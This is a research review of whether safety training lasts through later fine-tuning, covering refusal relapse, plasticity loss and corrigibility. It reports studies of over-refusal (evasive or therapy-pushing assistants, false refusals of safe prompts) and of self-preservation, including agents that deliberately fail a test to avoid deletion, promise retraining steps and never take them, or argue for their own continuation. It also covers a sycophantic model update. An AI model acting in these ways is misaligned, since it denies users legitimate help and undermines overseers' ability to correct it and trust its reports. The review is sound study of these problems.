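Refusal data is repetitive even when a model sees each example only once. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, tested whether this repetition makes refusals easier to lose. They trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts, and varied only the answers to the harmful ones. The answers were stock refusals, the usual answers of an instruction-tuned model, or varied explanations of why each request was harmful. They then trained every model on 10,000 more ordinary instructions.

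The table gives the share of harmful prompts that received a harmful answer before and after this last stage.

| Model | Stock refusals | Usual answers | Varied explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Models trained on varied explanations ended up the safest in every case, by 16 to 19 points compared with stock refusals. But they also started out the safest, so their final scores reflect both how much safety they learned and how much they kept. Varied explanations preserved clearly more safety than stock refusals only in Llama, where the harmful rate rose by 25.5 points, compared with 38.0. In Qwen it rose by 29.9 points with varied explanations and 25.6 with stock refusals. In both Qwen and Mistral, the harmful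 rate rose least in models trained on the usual answers.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a stock refusal is an outlier among the things a model would normally write, and that it is easy to learn and easy to overwrite. They have good evidence that it is easy to learn. A model learned a fixed refusal about as fast as an arbitrary unrelated sentence, reproducing either almost perfectly within about 100 steps. Both also produced gradients seven or eight times as large as those from varied answers. The evidence linking unusual answers to forgetting is weaker. Answers that the original model found less surprising tended to last better within each model, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.67, but the correlation across all three models was only 0.28.

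Their preference-training results show more clearly that even near-perfect refusal may not last through later training. After safety DPO on ordinary preference pairs, another Mistral model gave harmful answers to only 0.06% of harmful prompts. Fine-tuning on the same 10,000 ordinary instructions raised that to 75.4%. Vicuna-7B's rate rose from 7.6% to 48.5%.

### Subtracting ordinary drift

Some apparent relapse may be unrelated to the earlier safety training, because almost any fine-tuning disturbs a model somewhat. To account for this, an experimenter has to apply the same later fine-tuning to a model that did not receive the safety training.

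Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, did this for a different behavior. Language models often change a correct answer when the prompt contains a misleading hint, such as a user saying they think the answer is B. The study used four methods to train Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to ignore such hints, then fine-tuned every model for 125 steps on ordinary instructions.

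Suppose an untrained model follows misleading hints 50% of the time and training cuts this to 10%. Ordinary fine-tuning then raises the trained model's rate to 20%, and the same fine-tuning raises the untrained model's rate to 58%. The gap between the two models has shrunk from 40 points to 38, so the real relapse is 5%. Comparing the trained model only with its own earlier rate would put the relapse at 10 of 40 points, or 25%, because it would include the 8 points that fine-tuning also added to the untrained model.

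The Gemma models seemed to lose 19 to 45% of their improvement, but after Gupta and colleagues subtracted the untrained model's increase, none of the four losses could be told apart from seed noise. In Llama, the largest corrected loss was 16%, and its margin of error also included zero. The correction depends on the scale, since a different method showed the most relapse when they measured the change in log-odds.

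Short, harmless fine-tuning did little specific damage here. This does not show that such behavior is durable in general, because the later stage was brief and the margins were wide. Part of the later data also came from the same source as the ordinary instructions used in one of the four methods.

Some of the absolute losses in Zhang's safety tests could also be ordinary drift. Comparisons between two trained models are more reliable because both go through the same later stage, so the drift mostly cancels out.

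### Learning the behavior earlier

Developers usually add the target behavior after pretraining. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a model retains what it learns from the target data longer if that data first appears during pretraining. They pretrained models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters on web text, trained them on a smaller target dataset, and then fine-tuned them on unrelated data. In the main example, the target data was about music and the later data was about chemistry.

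Researchers trained small models on music text until their loss on unseen music text stopped improving, then trained them on chemistry. Mixing some of the music text into pretraining made almost no difference to the loss before the chemistry training, but the models that had seen more of it in pretraining forgot less about music afterward.

Those models had also seen more music data in total, so a further experiment fixed the total at one pass and varied only how much of it came during pretraining. Moving more of the data into pretraining made the models worse at music right after the target stage but better at it after the chemistry stage. This is the only experiment here that separates timing from amount. The paper is not entirely clear about the best split. It places it between the two extremes, but also describes retention as improving consistently as the pretraining share grows, which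 would favor putting all of the data into pretraining.

Feng and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network, which can't develop a new feature late in training if the feature's strength is exactly zero at the start. A model trained on the target data only at the end therefore has to learn the target behavior by altering features it also uses for other things, and later fine-tuning changes those features again. Early exposure lets the network build separate features, which later training on unrelated data doesn't change. If the later data opposed the target behavior, it would presumably change those separate features too, and the protection should be weaker.

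These experiments measured loss on text in very small models, so their results may not carry over to refusals. A result from a larger model is consistent with them. De la Fuente and Conmy took two public versions of Qwen3-32B that earlier researchers had trained to answer in line with a philosophy of impermanence. The target behavior was a reduction in self-interested misconduct, measured by how often the model chose murder or exfiltration (smuggling data out) in fictional scenarios. One version had only been fine-tuned on example answers. The other had first gone through midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, on documents about the philosophy.

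They then ran a wash-out test, which measures how much of a behavior disappears when training continues on harmless data. The harmless data here was the model's own answers to general prompts. At its worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model, and the midtrained version had lost 39%.

This was one run with one seed. Besides the difference in timing, the midtrained version was trained on more material about the subject, and the material was more varied. Any of these three differences could have made the behavior last longer.

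A related experiment varied when the harmless data was added. Mixing the model's own general answers into the fine-tuning from the start preserved both the target behavior and the model's score on hard science questions. Adding the same kind of data afterwards restored the science score but weakened the behavior. The effect of harmless data on a behavior can therefore depend on when it is added.

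### Amount, variety or timing

The table sorts the experiments by what changed in the earlier training and what came afterwards.

| Study | What differed in the earlier training | Later training | Did it oppose the behavior? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Amount: 1,000 to 10,000 examples | Examples of the opposite behavior | Yes | More training, faster loss |
| Plaut | Safety training or none | Preference for helpfulness | Partly | About 84% of the safety gain survived |
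| Sheikh | Repeated or fresh texts, with equal updates | Ordinary instructions, or puzzles with bare answers | Instructions no, puzzles partly | Repeated texts made the skill fragile |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stock or varied answers, with equal data | Ordinary instructions | No | Varied answers ended safer but did not always lose less |
| Gupta and colleagues | Four training methods | Ordinary instructions | No | Little loss beyond ordinary drift |
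| Feng and colleagues | Timing, with equal data in one test | Unrelated text | No | Earlier exposure, less forgetting |
| De la Fuente and Conmy | Midtraining or none | The model's own general answers | No | 39% lost with midtraining, 88% without |
| Bach and colleagues | Nothing | Harmless instructions with large or moderate gradients | No | Large gradients did the most damage |

Variety in the training texts is the best predictor so far of whether a trained behavior lasts, particularly whether the model keeps seeing the same texts. Sheikh's three models had equal amounts of training and nearly equal scores, but only the one trained on repeated texts broke. The pattern held across several runs and models, although the evidence comes from reasoning tasks, not safety training, and the closest safety experiment gave mixed results on retention.

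Early exposure helped in both studies that tested it, but one measured only text loss in tiny models, and the other used a single seed and compared conditions that differed in several ways.

The amount of safety training predicts poorly how long safety lasts. Only Ji and colleagues varied that amount directly, and in their experiments more training made the safe behavior easier to reverse with later data that directly opposed it. For harmless later data, no study in this group varied the amount of safety training while holding its content fixed, so there is no direct evidence here either that extra training makes safety last longer.

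The effect of extra training therefore probably depends more on whether it repeats old examples or adds new ones than on how long it lasts. After its first pass, the twelve-epoch political refusal run almost entirely repeated old examples. If the reasoning result carries over to refusals, the last eight passes could have made the model's refusals easier to remove, even though its refusal rate hardly changed.

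## Whether long training makes a model harder to correct

If repeating the same refusals makes them easier to remove, it should also make them easier to correct when a model refuses too much. But Lambert warns that models with a lot of post-training can be much harder to change.

A model can lack corrigibility, or openness to correction, in two ways. Further training may have little effect on it because it has lost plasticity, the readiness to take on new behavior. Or the model may say or do things that would prevent the correction, such as arguing against its own replacement or not running a shutdown command. Each needs separate evidence, because a model that objects to retraining may still change easily when retrained.

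### Longer pretraining and damage from fine-tuning

Most of the evidence on plasticity comes from pretraining. Springer and colleagues instruction-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining. The untuned model kept improving as pretraining went on, but after tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion and only about as well as one trained on 1.5 trillion. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

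To look for the cause, the researchers trained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more this noise damaged its predictions of ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate similarly did more damage after longer pretraining. The researchers call this pattern "progressive sensitivity".

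They also proved that it occurs in a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. When the network learns its $n$th feature, of strength $\sigma_n$, its loss after the noise changes by at least

$$2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\gamma$ is the size of the noise. The second term is the benefit of knowing the feature, and the first is the extra damage that noise can now do. Suppose $2d\gamma^2 = 0.5$. A feature of strength 2 brings a benefit of 4 and adds damage of 1. A feature of strength 0.3 brings a benefit of only 0.09 and adds damage of 0.15, so the noisy network would have been better off without it.

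A sensitive model still changes readily under new training but loses old abilities in the process. A model that has lost plasticity has trouble learning the new task at all. A developer could find either model hard to correct. A lower learning rate protects a sensitive model's old abilities but also limits how much the model learns. In some of the small-model experiments, very long pretraining hurt performance on the new task even at the best learning rate.

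The number of tokens may cause this sensitivity only indirectly. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace it to the falling learning rate late in pretraining. Large steps are unstable where the loss curves steeply, so a high learning rate keeps the weights out of those regions. In plain gradient descent, the limit on this curvature, called sharpness, is about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. As the rate falls, the model can settle in a sharper region, where a small change in the weights has a larger effect.

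The best evidence comes from SmolLM3-3B, an open model trained at a constant learning rate before a final decay. Its sharpness stayed flat until the decay began and then rose steeply, and forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. Sharpness probably isn't the full explanation. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) used local curvature to predict the damage from fine-tuning and usually overestimated it, especially after longer pretraining.

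Safety fine-tuning also often ends with a decaying learning rate. If the decay has the same effect there, it could make refusals easier to disturb regardless of how many epochs the run lasted, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Losing the ability to learn

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured plasticity more directly. They trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters (not counting word embeddings) on a repeating cycle of eight languages, switching languages every 5 billion tokens. After each cycle, they copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese, which the main run never included, and measured how quickly the copy's loss fell.

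At first, most of the models learned Vietnamese faster after more cycles, presumably because knowing other languages helped. Every model eventually became slower to learn it. The decline began after the first cycle in the smallest models but only after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. For a model with $P$ parameters, they estimate that it begins after about

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\, P^{0.83}$$

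blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8.

Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed together throughout, so the loss did not require abrupt changes of language. Learning-rate decay can't explain the result, because the rate stayed constant after a short warm-up. None of the signs examined inside the networks, such as inactive units and growing weights, tracked the decline in every model.

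Extrapolating the formula puts the onset at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that this agrees with what Springer and colleagues found at those sizes. The agreement is suggestive, but one study mainly measured the loss of old abilities, while the other measured how fast a model learns something new.

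Safety training uses far less data. The twelve-epoch political refusal run trained the model on about 480,000 examples, counting repeats. Even at 500 tokens each, that is 240 million tokens, while the formula predicts that plasticity loss begins at roughly 10 trillion for an 8-billion-parameter model. The run therefore probably didn't cause the same kind of plasticity loss. The comparison is loose, though, because the formula describes training on varied new text and the run repeated a narrow set of examples.

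The settings used in pretraining can matter, as well as its length. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. They pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with up to 4 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Models pretrained with more weight decay than the usual 0.1 generally learned the new tasks better.

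One OLMo-2 model had a slightly worse pretraining loss with a weight decay of 0.3 than with 0.1 (2.621 against 2.609), but it did noticeably better after fine-tuning. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest pretraining loss would have picked the one that responded less well to fine-tuning.

One of the twelve tasks was safety. Han and colleagues mixed 300 to 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions and scored the harmfulness of the answers to 100 harmful prompts. They report that higher weight decay during pretraining helped on this task too. So a model's pretraining can affect how easily it learns to be safe, but the experiment didn't test how easily it can change again afterward. The added plasticity sometimes came with more forgetting of earlier abilities.

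### Supervised training before reinforcement learning

The nearest evidence on long post-training comes from *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), which compares how much models gain from reinforcement learning after moderate supervised fine-tuning and after far too much of it. The over-trained models started reinforcement learning with large changes in their weights and overconfident token probabilities, and they gained significantly less from it. Their gradients were much larger throughout, but their weights moved less, perhaps because gradients from different batches partly canceled out.

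A longer supervised stage does not always have this effect. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) began reinforcement learning from four checkpoints between 1,000 and 4,000 supervised steps. The gains from reinforcement learning rose sharply at about 2,000 supervised steps and held up at later checkpoints, where the model fitted the supervised data more closely. Supervised training may have stopped before the model became overconfident.

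Overconfidence matters more in reinforcement learning because the model has to produce a better answer before the reward can reinforce it. In supervised training, the data supplies that answer. The toy case with a single prompt shows how large the difference can be. With $p$ and $z$ again the probability and log-odds of refusal, suppose the model earns a reward of 1 for answering and 0 for refusing. The log-odds then change at the rate

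$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -p(1-p)$$

and it takes time $2z + e^{z} - e^{-z}$ to bring the model back to even odds. The table compares this with supervised training on the helpful answer.

| Refusal probability at the start | Time to reach 0.5 with supervised training | Time to reach 0.5 with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 13.3 |
| 0.99 | 5.6 | 108.2 |
| 0.999 | 7.9 | 1,012.8 |

Some reinforcement learning methods speed up the slow part by rescaling the rewards within each group of sampled answers, but this helps only if at least one answer in the group is helpful. With 16 samples, the chance of that is 81% if the model refuses 90% of the time, 15% if it refuses 99% of the time, and under 2% if it refuses 99.9% of the time.

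Overtrained refusals could therefore be quick to correct with examples and very slow to correct with rewards alone. A developer who tried only reinforcement learning might conclude that the model had become rigid. The effect on refusals is still a prediction, because the calculation assumes plain gradient descent and a single prompt, and the two studies of supervised checkpoints measured task performance rather than refusals.

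### When a correction seems to fail

A correction can also fail because the new data does little to push the model toward different behavior. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the stances that models expressed across successive stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning largely set those stances, and preference optimization on widely used datasets barely changed them. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets expressed similar values, so training on them did little to favor one stance over another. When the researchers built data with a wider gap between the values in the two answers, preference optimization could override the stances learned earlier.

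The content of earlier training matters too. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) gave copies of a model 500 million tokens of either web text or safety data at the end of pretraining, followed by the same supervised fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the copies trained on safety data refused no more than the others, but they kept more of their refusals through DPO and through reinforcement learning on mathematics. A developer would want correct refusals to last, but the same resistance to change would make mistaken ones harder to remove.

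#### Switching between good and bad advice

*An Emergent Mirage* tested whether a model becomes slower to change when training repeatedly reverses direction. It used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and about 6,000 financial questions, each with a safe answer and a risky one. Some runs trained on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, while others used the opposite order. Each stage lasted about 700 steps. At regular checkpoints, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each of eight unrelated questions, and a judge model counted those that were coherent but clearly misaligned.

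The first results suggested that the model had become resistant to further training on risky advice. Initial training on risky advice caused a large rise in misaligned answers, and about 40 safe examples were enough to bring the rate down sharply. When the researchers then switched back to risky advice, the model stayed aligned.

However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers rewrote the answers to similar lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again, so the apparent resistance had come mostly from the difference in length. It is less clear how much of the fast recovery also came from length. According to the abstract, the fast recovery largely disappeared with matched answers, but according to the caption of the plot for those runs, the model realigned soon afterward.

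Three stages are also too few to show a gradual loss of plasticity, and every stage was the same length. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether a longer period of good training would have made the model harder to change.

### What models say about shutdown and change

The best-known evidence that more training increases stated resistance is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), which used language models to write large sets of test questions, some about the model's own goals and survival. According to the summary in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), larger models more often expressed a wish to keep their goals, and more reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increased the stated preference for avoiding shutdown.

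This finding is unusual because it concerns the amount of training, not just differences between finished models. But it covers only old models' answers to a questionnaire. It also doesn't show whether the increase came after the models had learned to be helpful and harmless, which would have to be true if overtraining were the cause.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) put some of the same questions to newer models. In one, the model reads that its developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug it, and is asked how it feels. Claude Sonnet 4 denied any preference for survival when it answered at once. With more reasoning, it expressed such a preference more often, though it also questioned whether the preference was real. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 instead expressed less self-preservation as they reasoned for longer. A model's answers can therefore change with the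 length of its reasoning, without any further training.

Later work still finds an effect of model size. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. Some outcomes involved a future reversal of the model's own preferences. As the reversals became more severe, the estimated value of these outcomes fell more in larger models. Larger models also differ in many other ways, including how much training they had, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training length.

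#### A test that swaps the roles

Safety training may teach a model to deny wanting to survive without changing how it decides. To get around this, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models the same upgrade decision twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. They counted a model as biased if it favored its own side both times, although the performance figures had not changed.

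The rate of bias across 1,000 scenarios ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for Grok 4 Fast without reasoning, and 13 of the 23 models were above 40%. Some of this bias may be ordinary role-play, since a model cast as a candidate may argue for itself as part of the role. Qwen3-8B's rate was 41.6% with reasoning and 85.6% without, so the score depends heavily on how the model is run.

A model might also go along with its training to avoid being changed by it. Its statements and good behavior would then be weak evidence of how open it is to correction.

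### What agents do

Agents with access to software tools can act on decisions about themselves as well as talk about them. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 recent models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person leaves such a decision to the agent, such as whether to accept retraining, give up computing power or report its own fault. The benchmark counts anything the agent does to prevent, delay or reverse the change as self-preservation, whatever the agent's reason.

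This happened in 26.4% of 6,944 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro (64%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (61%) had some of the highest rates, while Gemini 4 Argon (4%) and Claude Opus 5.5 had some of the lowest. In 35% of the self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the step and never did, so a test that checks only the conversation would miss many of them.

Some agents did seem to respond to a threat to themselves. They deliberately failed a short knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. But agents resisted a cost cut more often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64% of runs) than when it would remove the agent (51%). Concern for the task therefore explains part of the behavior. The study compared finished models and did not vary their training.

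Earlier shutdown experiments can be interpreted in more than one way. In a study by Schlatter and colleagues, models worked through a series of problems and then learned that asking for the next one would run a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that most of the results for twelve of the models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

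Training can create this kind of behavior if the data contains it. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to value its continued operation. One of the example answers was that the model was not biologically alive but that a shutdown would lose context and unfinished work. They tested the model in 36 new conversations about events such as shutdown and replacement. In one, it was a university help-desk assistant during an account migration, and it argued clearly for its own continuation without refusing or deceiving anyone. Training a persona with no view about its own survival might not have this effect.

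### Judgments that resist a new policy

A model can also hold to a trained judgment without any concern for itself. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) studied this from the position of an operator, a company that builds a service on someone else's model. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to decide whether to remove or allow 500 medical claims and 500 social media posts, first without a policy and then with a looser or stricter one.

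The override success rate is the share of the model's original decisions that changed under the new policy: removals it now allowed under the looser policy, or approvals it now removed under the stricter one. The share that didn't change is called alignment inertia. The table gives the success rate with the policy only in the prompt, then after LoRA fine-tuning on examples of the policy.

| Model and material | Looser policy | Stricter policy |
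|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical claims | 69.4% → 33.1% | 10.2% → 45.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, posts | 50.9% → 60.6% | 48.0% → 21.3% |
| Mistral-7B, medical claims | 80.0% → 59.0% | 67.4% → 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B, posts | 73.4% → 64.0% | 58.1% → 11.6% |

Fine-tuning lowered the success rate in six of the eight cases, which suggests that the models had become harder to correct, but three of those six used only 515 or 527 training examples instead of the planned 1,500 because suitable examples ran out. Barreto and colleagues warn that, for Llama with the looser medical policy, this shortage probably biased the model toward removal.

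The success measure is a bigger problem. Llama had first allowed 127 of the posts, and the reported rates imply that 99 of these were neither hateful nor offensive. The stricter policy was to remove slurs and other offensive language, so it gave the model little reason to remove those 99. After fine-tuning, the model left 94 of them up, and the measure counted all 94 as failures. The model removed 22 of the 28 hateful or offensive posts. It may therefore have learned the policy fairly well, and the success rate may be as low as 21.3% mostly because of how success was counted.

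The same problem could explain part of the inertia elsewhere in the table. For instance, a strict medical policy should still allow claims that mainstream medicine supports, but allowing them counts as a failure in Llama's 10.2% success rate. Some of the inertia is probably real, since the fine-tuned Llama still allowed six posts that the policy clearly covered. However, both models were finished products, so even real inertia wouldn't show that longer safety training had caused it.

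### Whether extra safety training is to blame

None of these studies shows that extra refusal, harmlessness or persona training by itself makes a model less corrigible in either sense. The closest evidence is the result from Perez and colleagues for stated resistance, and the over-trained supervised models for loss of plasticity. In the rebound experiments, models trained on more safety examples changed faster when trained on opposing data, which suggests the opposite.

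A direct test could use checkpoints from a single refusal run, saved from when the model reaches its target until many epochs later. An experimenter would correct each checkpoint's over-refusal in two ways, once with supervised training and once with reinforcement learning, and compare how many steps each takes. If real models behave like the toy case, later checkpoints should need only slightly more supervised training than earlier ones but far more reinforcement learning. Before either correction, the experimenter could also have each checkpoint act as an agent that has to approve its own retraining, to test whether resistance in words or actions grows over the run.

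## What developers have reported about their own models

Developers save checkpoints throughout the largest training runs, so they could carry out many of the tests missing from the research literature. Their published reports cover models that millions of people have used, but rarely include experiments that vary only the length of training.

### Assistants that recommended therapy

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) described an early case of harmlessness training that went too far. The team trained models of up to 52 billion parameters against a reward model fitted to human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers picked the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful answer, which the reward model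 learned to score low.

Bai and colleagues reported that, at an earlier stage of their project, many of their trained models gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive. The models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model can score well on a hostile prompt just by recognizing it and replying that it can't answer, which is easier than learning to be useful.

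Scores from one run support this explanation. The harmlessness score rose to the top of the range in the reward model's training data, while the helpfulness score stayed well inside its range. The KL penalty also did little to constrain the model. Its weight was 0.001 and the divergence was usually below 100, so it usually took less than 0.1 off the reward. A reward gap of 0.1 corresponds to preferring one answer over another 52.5% of the time.

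Those score curves covered different lengths of training, but the exaggerated answers were simply something the researchers noticed in heavily optimized models. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts rather than training for less time. They also attributed it to the data, in which crowdworkers had marked the worst answers, so the model learned what to avoid but never saw a good reply to a harmful request.

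### Harsh answers and stock reassurance

Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human harmlessness labels with a model's judgments. A judge model compared two answers to a harmful prompt according to a written principle, and a reward model learned from its choices. The researchers found that over-trained assistants became too harsh with people who sent harmful prompts, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies.

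The remedies they list all changed the reward. They rewrote the principles to discourage accusatory answers, used 16 principles instead of one, and made the judge's labels less extreme. A reward model that fits a label exactly gives the two answers scores that differ by the label's log-odds, which is 4.6 for a label of 99% and 0.4 for a label of 60%. When the judge reasoned step by step, its labels were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. Without this limit, the assistants learned to give more extreme answers. Zhu and colleagues' softer labels work the same way. The evidence for these remedies is informal because the researchers judged the improvement by reading answers.

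They also compared snapshots (checkpoints) from the same runs, which does vary training length. Crowdworkers chose between answers from different snapshots, and their choices were converted into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. In the model trained on human feedback for both helpfulness and harmlessness, the harmlessness rating fell late in training. Yet a separate model scored answers to 64 hostile prompts as less and less harmful as training continued.

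Bai and colleagues suspect that the model was becoming more evasive. They had told crowdworkers to prefer the more open and thoughtful of two equally harmless answers, so a model that increasingly replied "I can't answer that" would lose comparisons even as it became safer. The harmlessness rating of a model trained only for helpfulness also fell late in training, but its answers were becoming more harmful. A falling rating could therefore result from either evasive or harmful answers.

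This is the clearest sign of overtraining in the developers' reports, although the researchers inferred the evasiveness rather than measured it. The prompts were hostile, so the result concerns how the model refused harmful requests, not whether it refused safe ones. The reward was also faulty, because the human preference data came from a period when the instructions favored evasive answers. The decline therefore looks like the reward over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured. The assistants trained with written principles were almost never evasive.

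### More safety data in Llama 2

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained six versions of a model with different amounts of safety data. Each version trained for two epochs on about 900,000 helpfulness examples plus 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. Training length stayed nearly constant because the largest mix needed only about 11% more updates than the smallest.

Safety scores improved greatly as the safety data increased, and the average helpfulness score did not fall. False refusals rose from 0.006% to 0.05% on ordinary prompts, or from one refusal to eight. On 210 borderline prompts, which look dangerous but are safe, they rose from 15% to 27%. The model refused a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, for example, and warned about cocaine, though Christmas crack is a kind of sweet.

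A low overall rate can hide this problem. If one request in a hundred is borderline, then at Meta's highest rates the model would wrongly refuse about 0.3% of all requests, and roughly five in six of those refusals would be on borderline requests. People who often ask about medicine or security might run into these refusals every day, even though most users would never notice them.

Meta's sample answers suggest that some false refusals appear after most of the safety gain. When asked for "spicy" jokes for a comedy roast, the model gave an answer with a safety score of 0.18 with 10% of the safety data, 0.91 with 25% and 0.93 with all of it. When asked to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza, the model stayed in character with half of the data. With all of the data, it declined an invitation to get pizza and objected to the word "abomination". Meta chose these single answers as illustrations,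 so they show that late false refusals can happen but not how common they are.

The rise on borderline prompts was modest compared with what Kim and Kim found. They tested a Llama-3.1-8B model on OKTest, another set of safe prompts that look harmful. The model answered 44% of them after training on 256 bare refusal statements and only 20% after training on 2,048. Meta's data always contained at least nine helpfulness examples for each safety example, a far larger share than in Kim and Kim's runs. That may explain the difference, though the models and tests also differed.

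The right share of safety data also depends on the model. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share than its 70-billion-parameter models to be about as safe. Balancing unsafe answers against false refusals was also harder in the smaller models. A share that works for one model could therefore be too much for another.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

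In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, an explanation that Willison (2025) quoted and called relatively thin.

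OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal but 2 points higher in user ratings. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall, so training discourages flattery. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher, so training encourages flattery. Under the second weighting, stopping earlier would mean less flattery, but no stopping point would make the model franker than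 it was at the start.

A badly weighted reward is therefore the better explanation. If overtraining were the cause, an earlier checkpoint from the same run should have had the wanted improvements without the flattery. OpenAI's account doesn't mention such a checkpoint or the length of training. Longer training could still have made the problem worse, because user ratings only approximate what is good for users.

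OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the update's sycophancy. Scores on existing evaluations were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. It has since added such tests and now treats behavior problems as a reason to block a launch.

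### Over-refusal in recent models

Developers now publish a system card, a long report on safety and other tests, with most major models. The table summarizes what they reported about over-refusal in 2026. It draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, and its earlier cards for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Mythos 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.

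| Model | Refusals of safe requests | Handling of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Substantially fewer than Opus 4.7 | Generally as good as Opus 4.7 or better |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Very low rates | Similar to earlier models, but worse in some conversations about self-harm |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (June), cybersecurity coding tests | More than Sonnet 4.6 | Refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 |
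| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Among the lowest rates of any recent model | High rate of harmless answers |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Fewer than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 | Safer than both |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Rare | Undesirable answers to single requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models |

These descriptions can't be used to rank the companies. OpenAI built its harmful-request tests around cases that its earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A rate also depends on how many borderline requests a test contains, as the Llama 2 results show.

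Among models from the same company, safety and over-refusal did not always rise together. Sonnet 5 became stricter with both malicious and legitimate coding requests, as if it had moved along the common curve that Lu and colleagues found. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8 improved on both measures, so a model can become safer without refusing more safe requests. However, none of these comparisons isolates the effect of training length. OpenAI, for example, made changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

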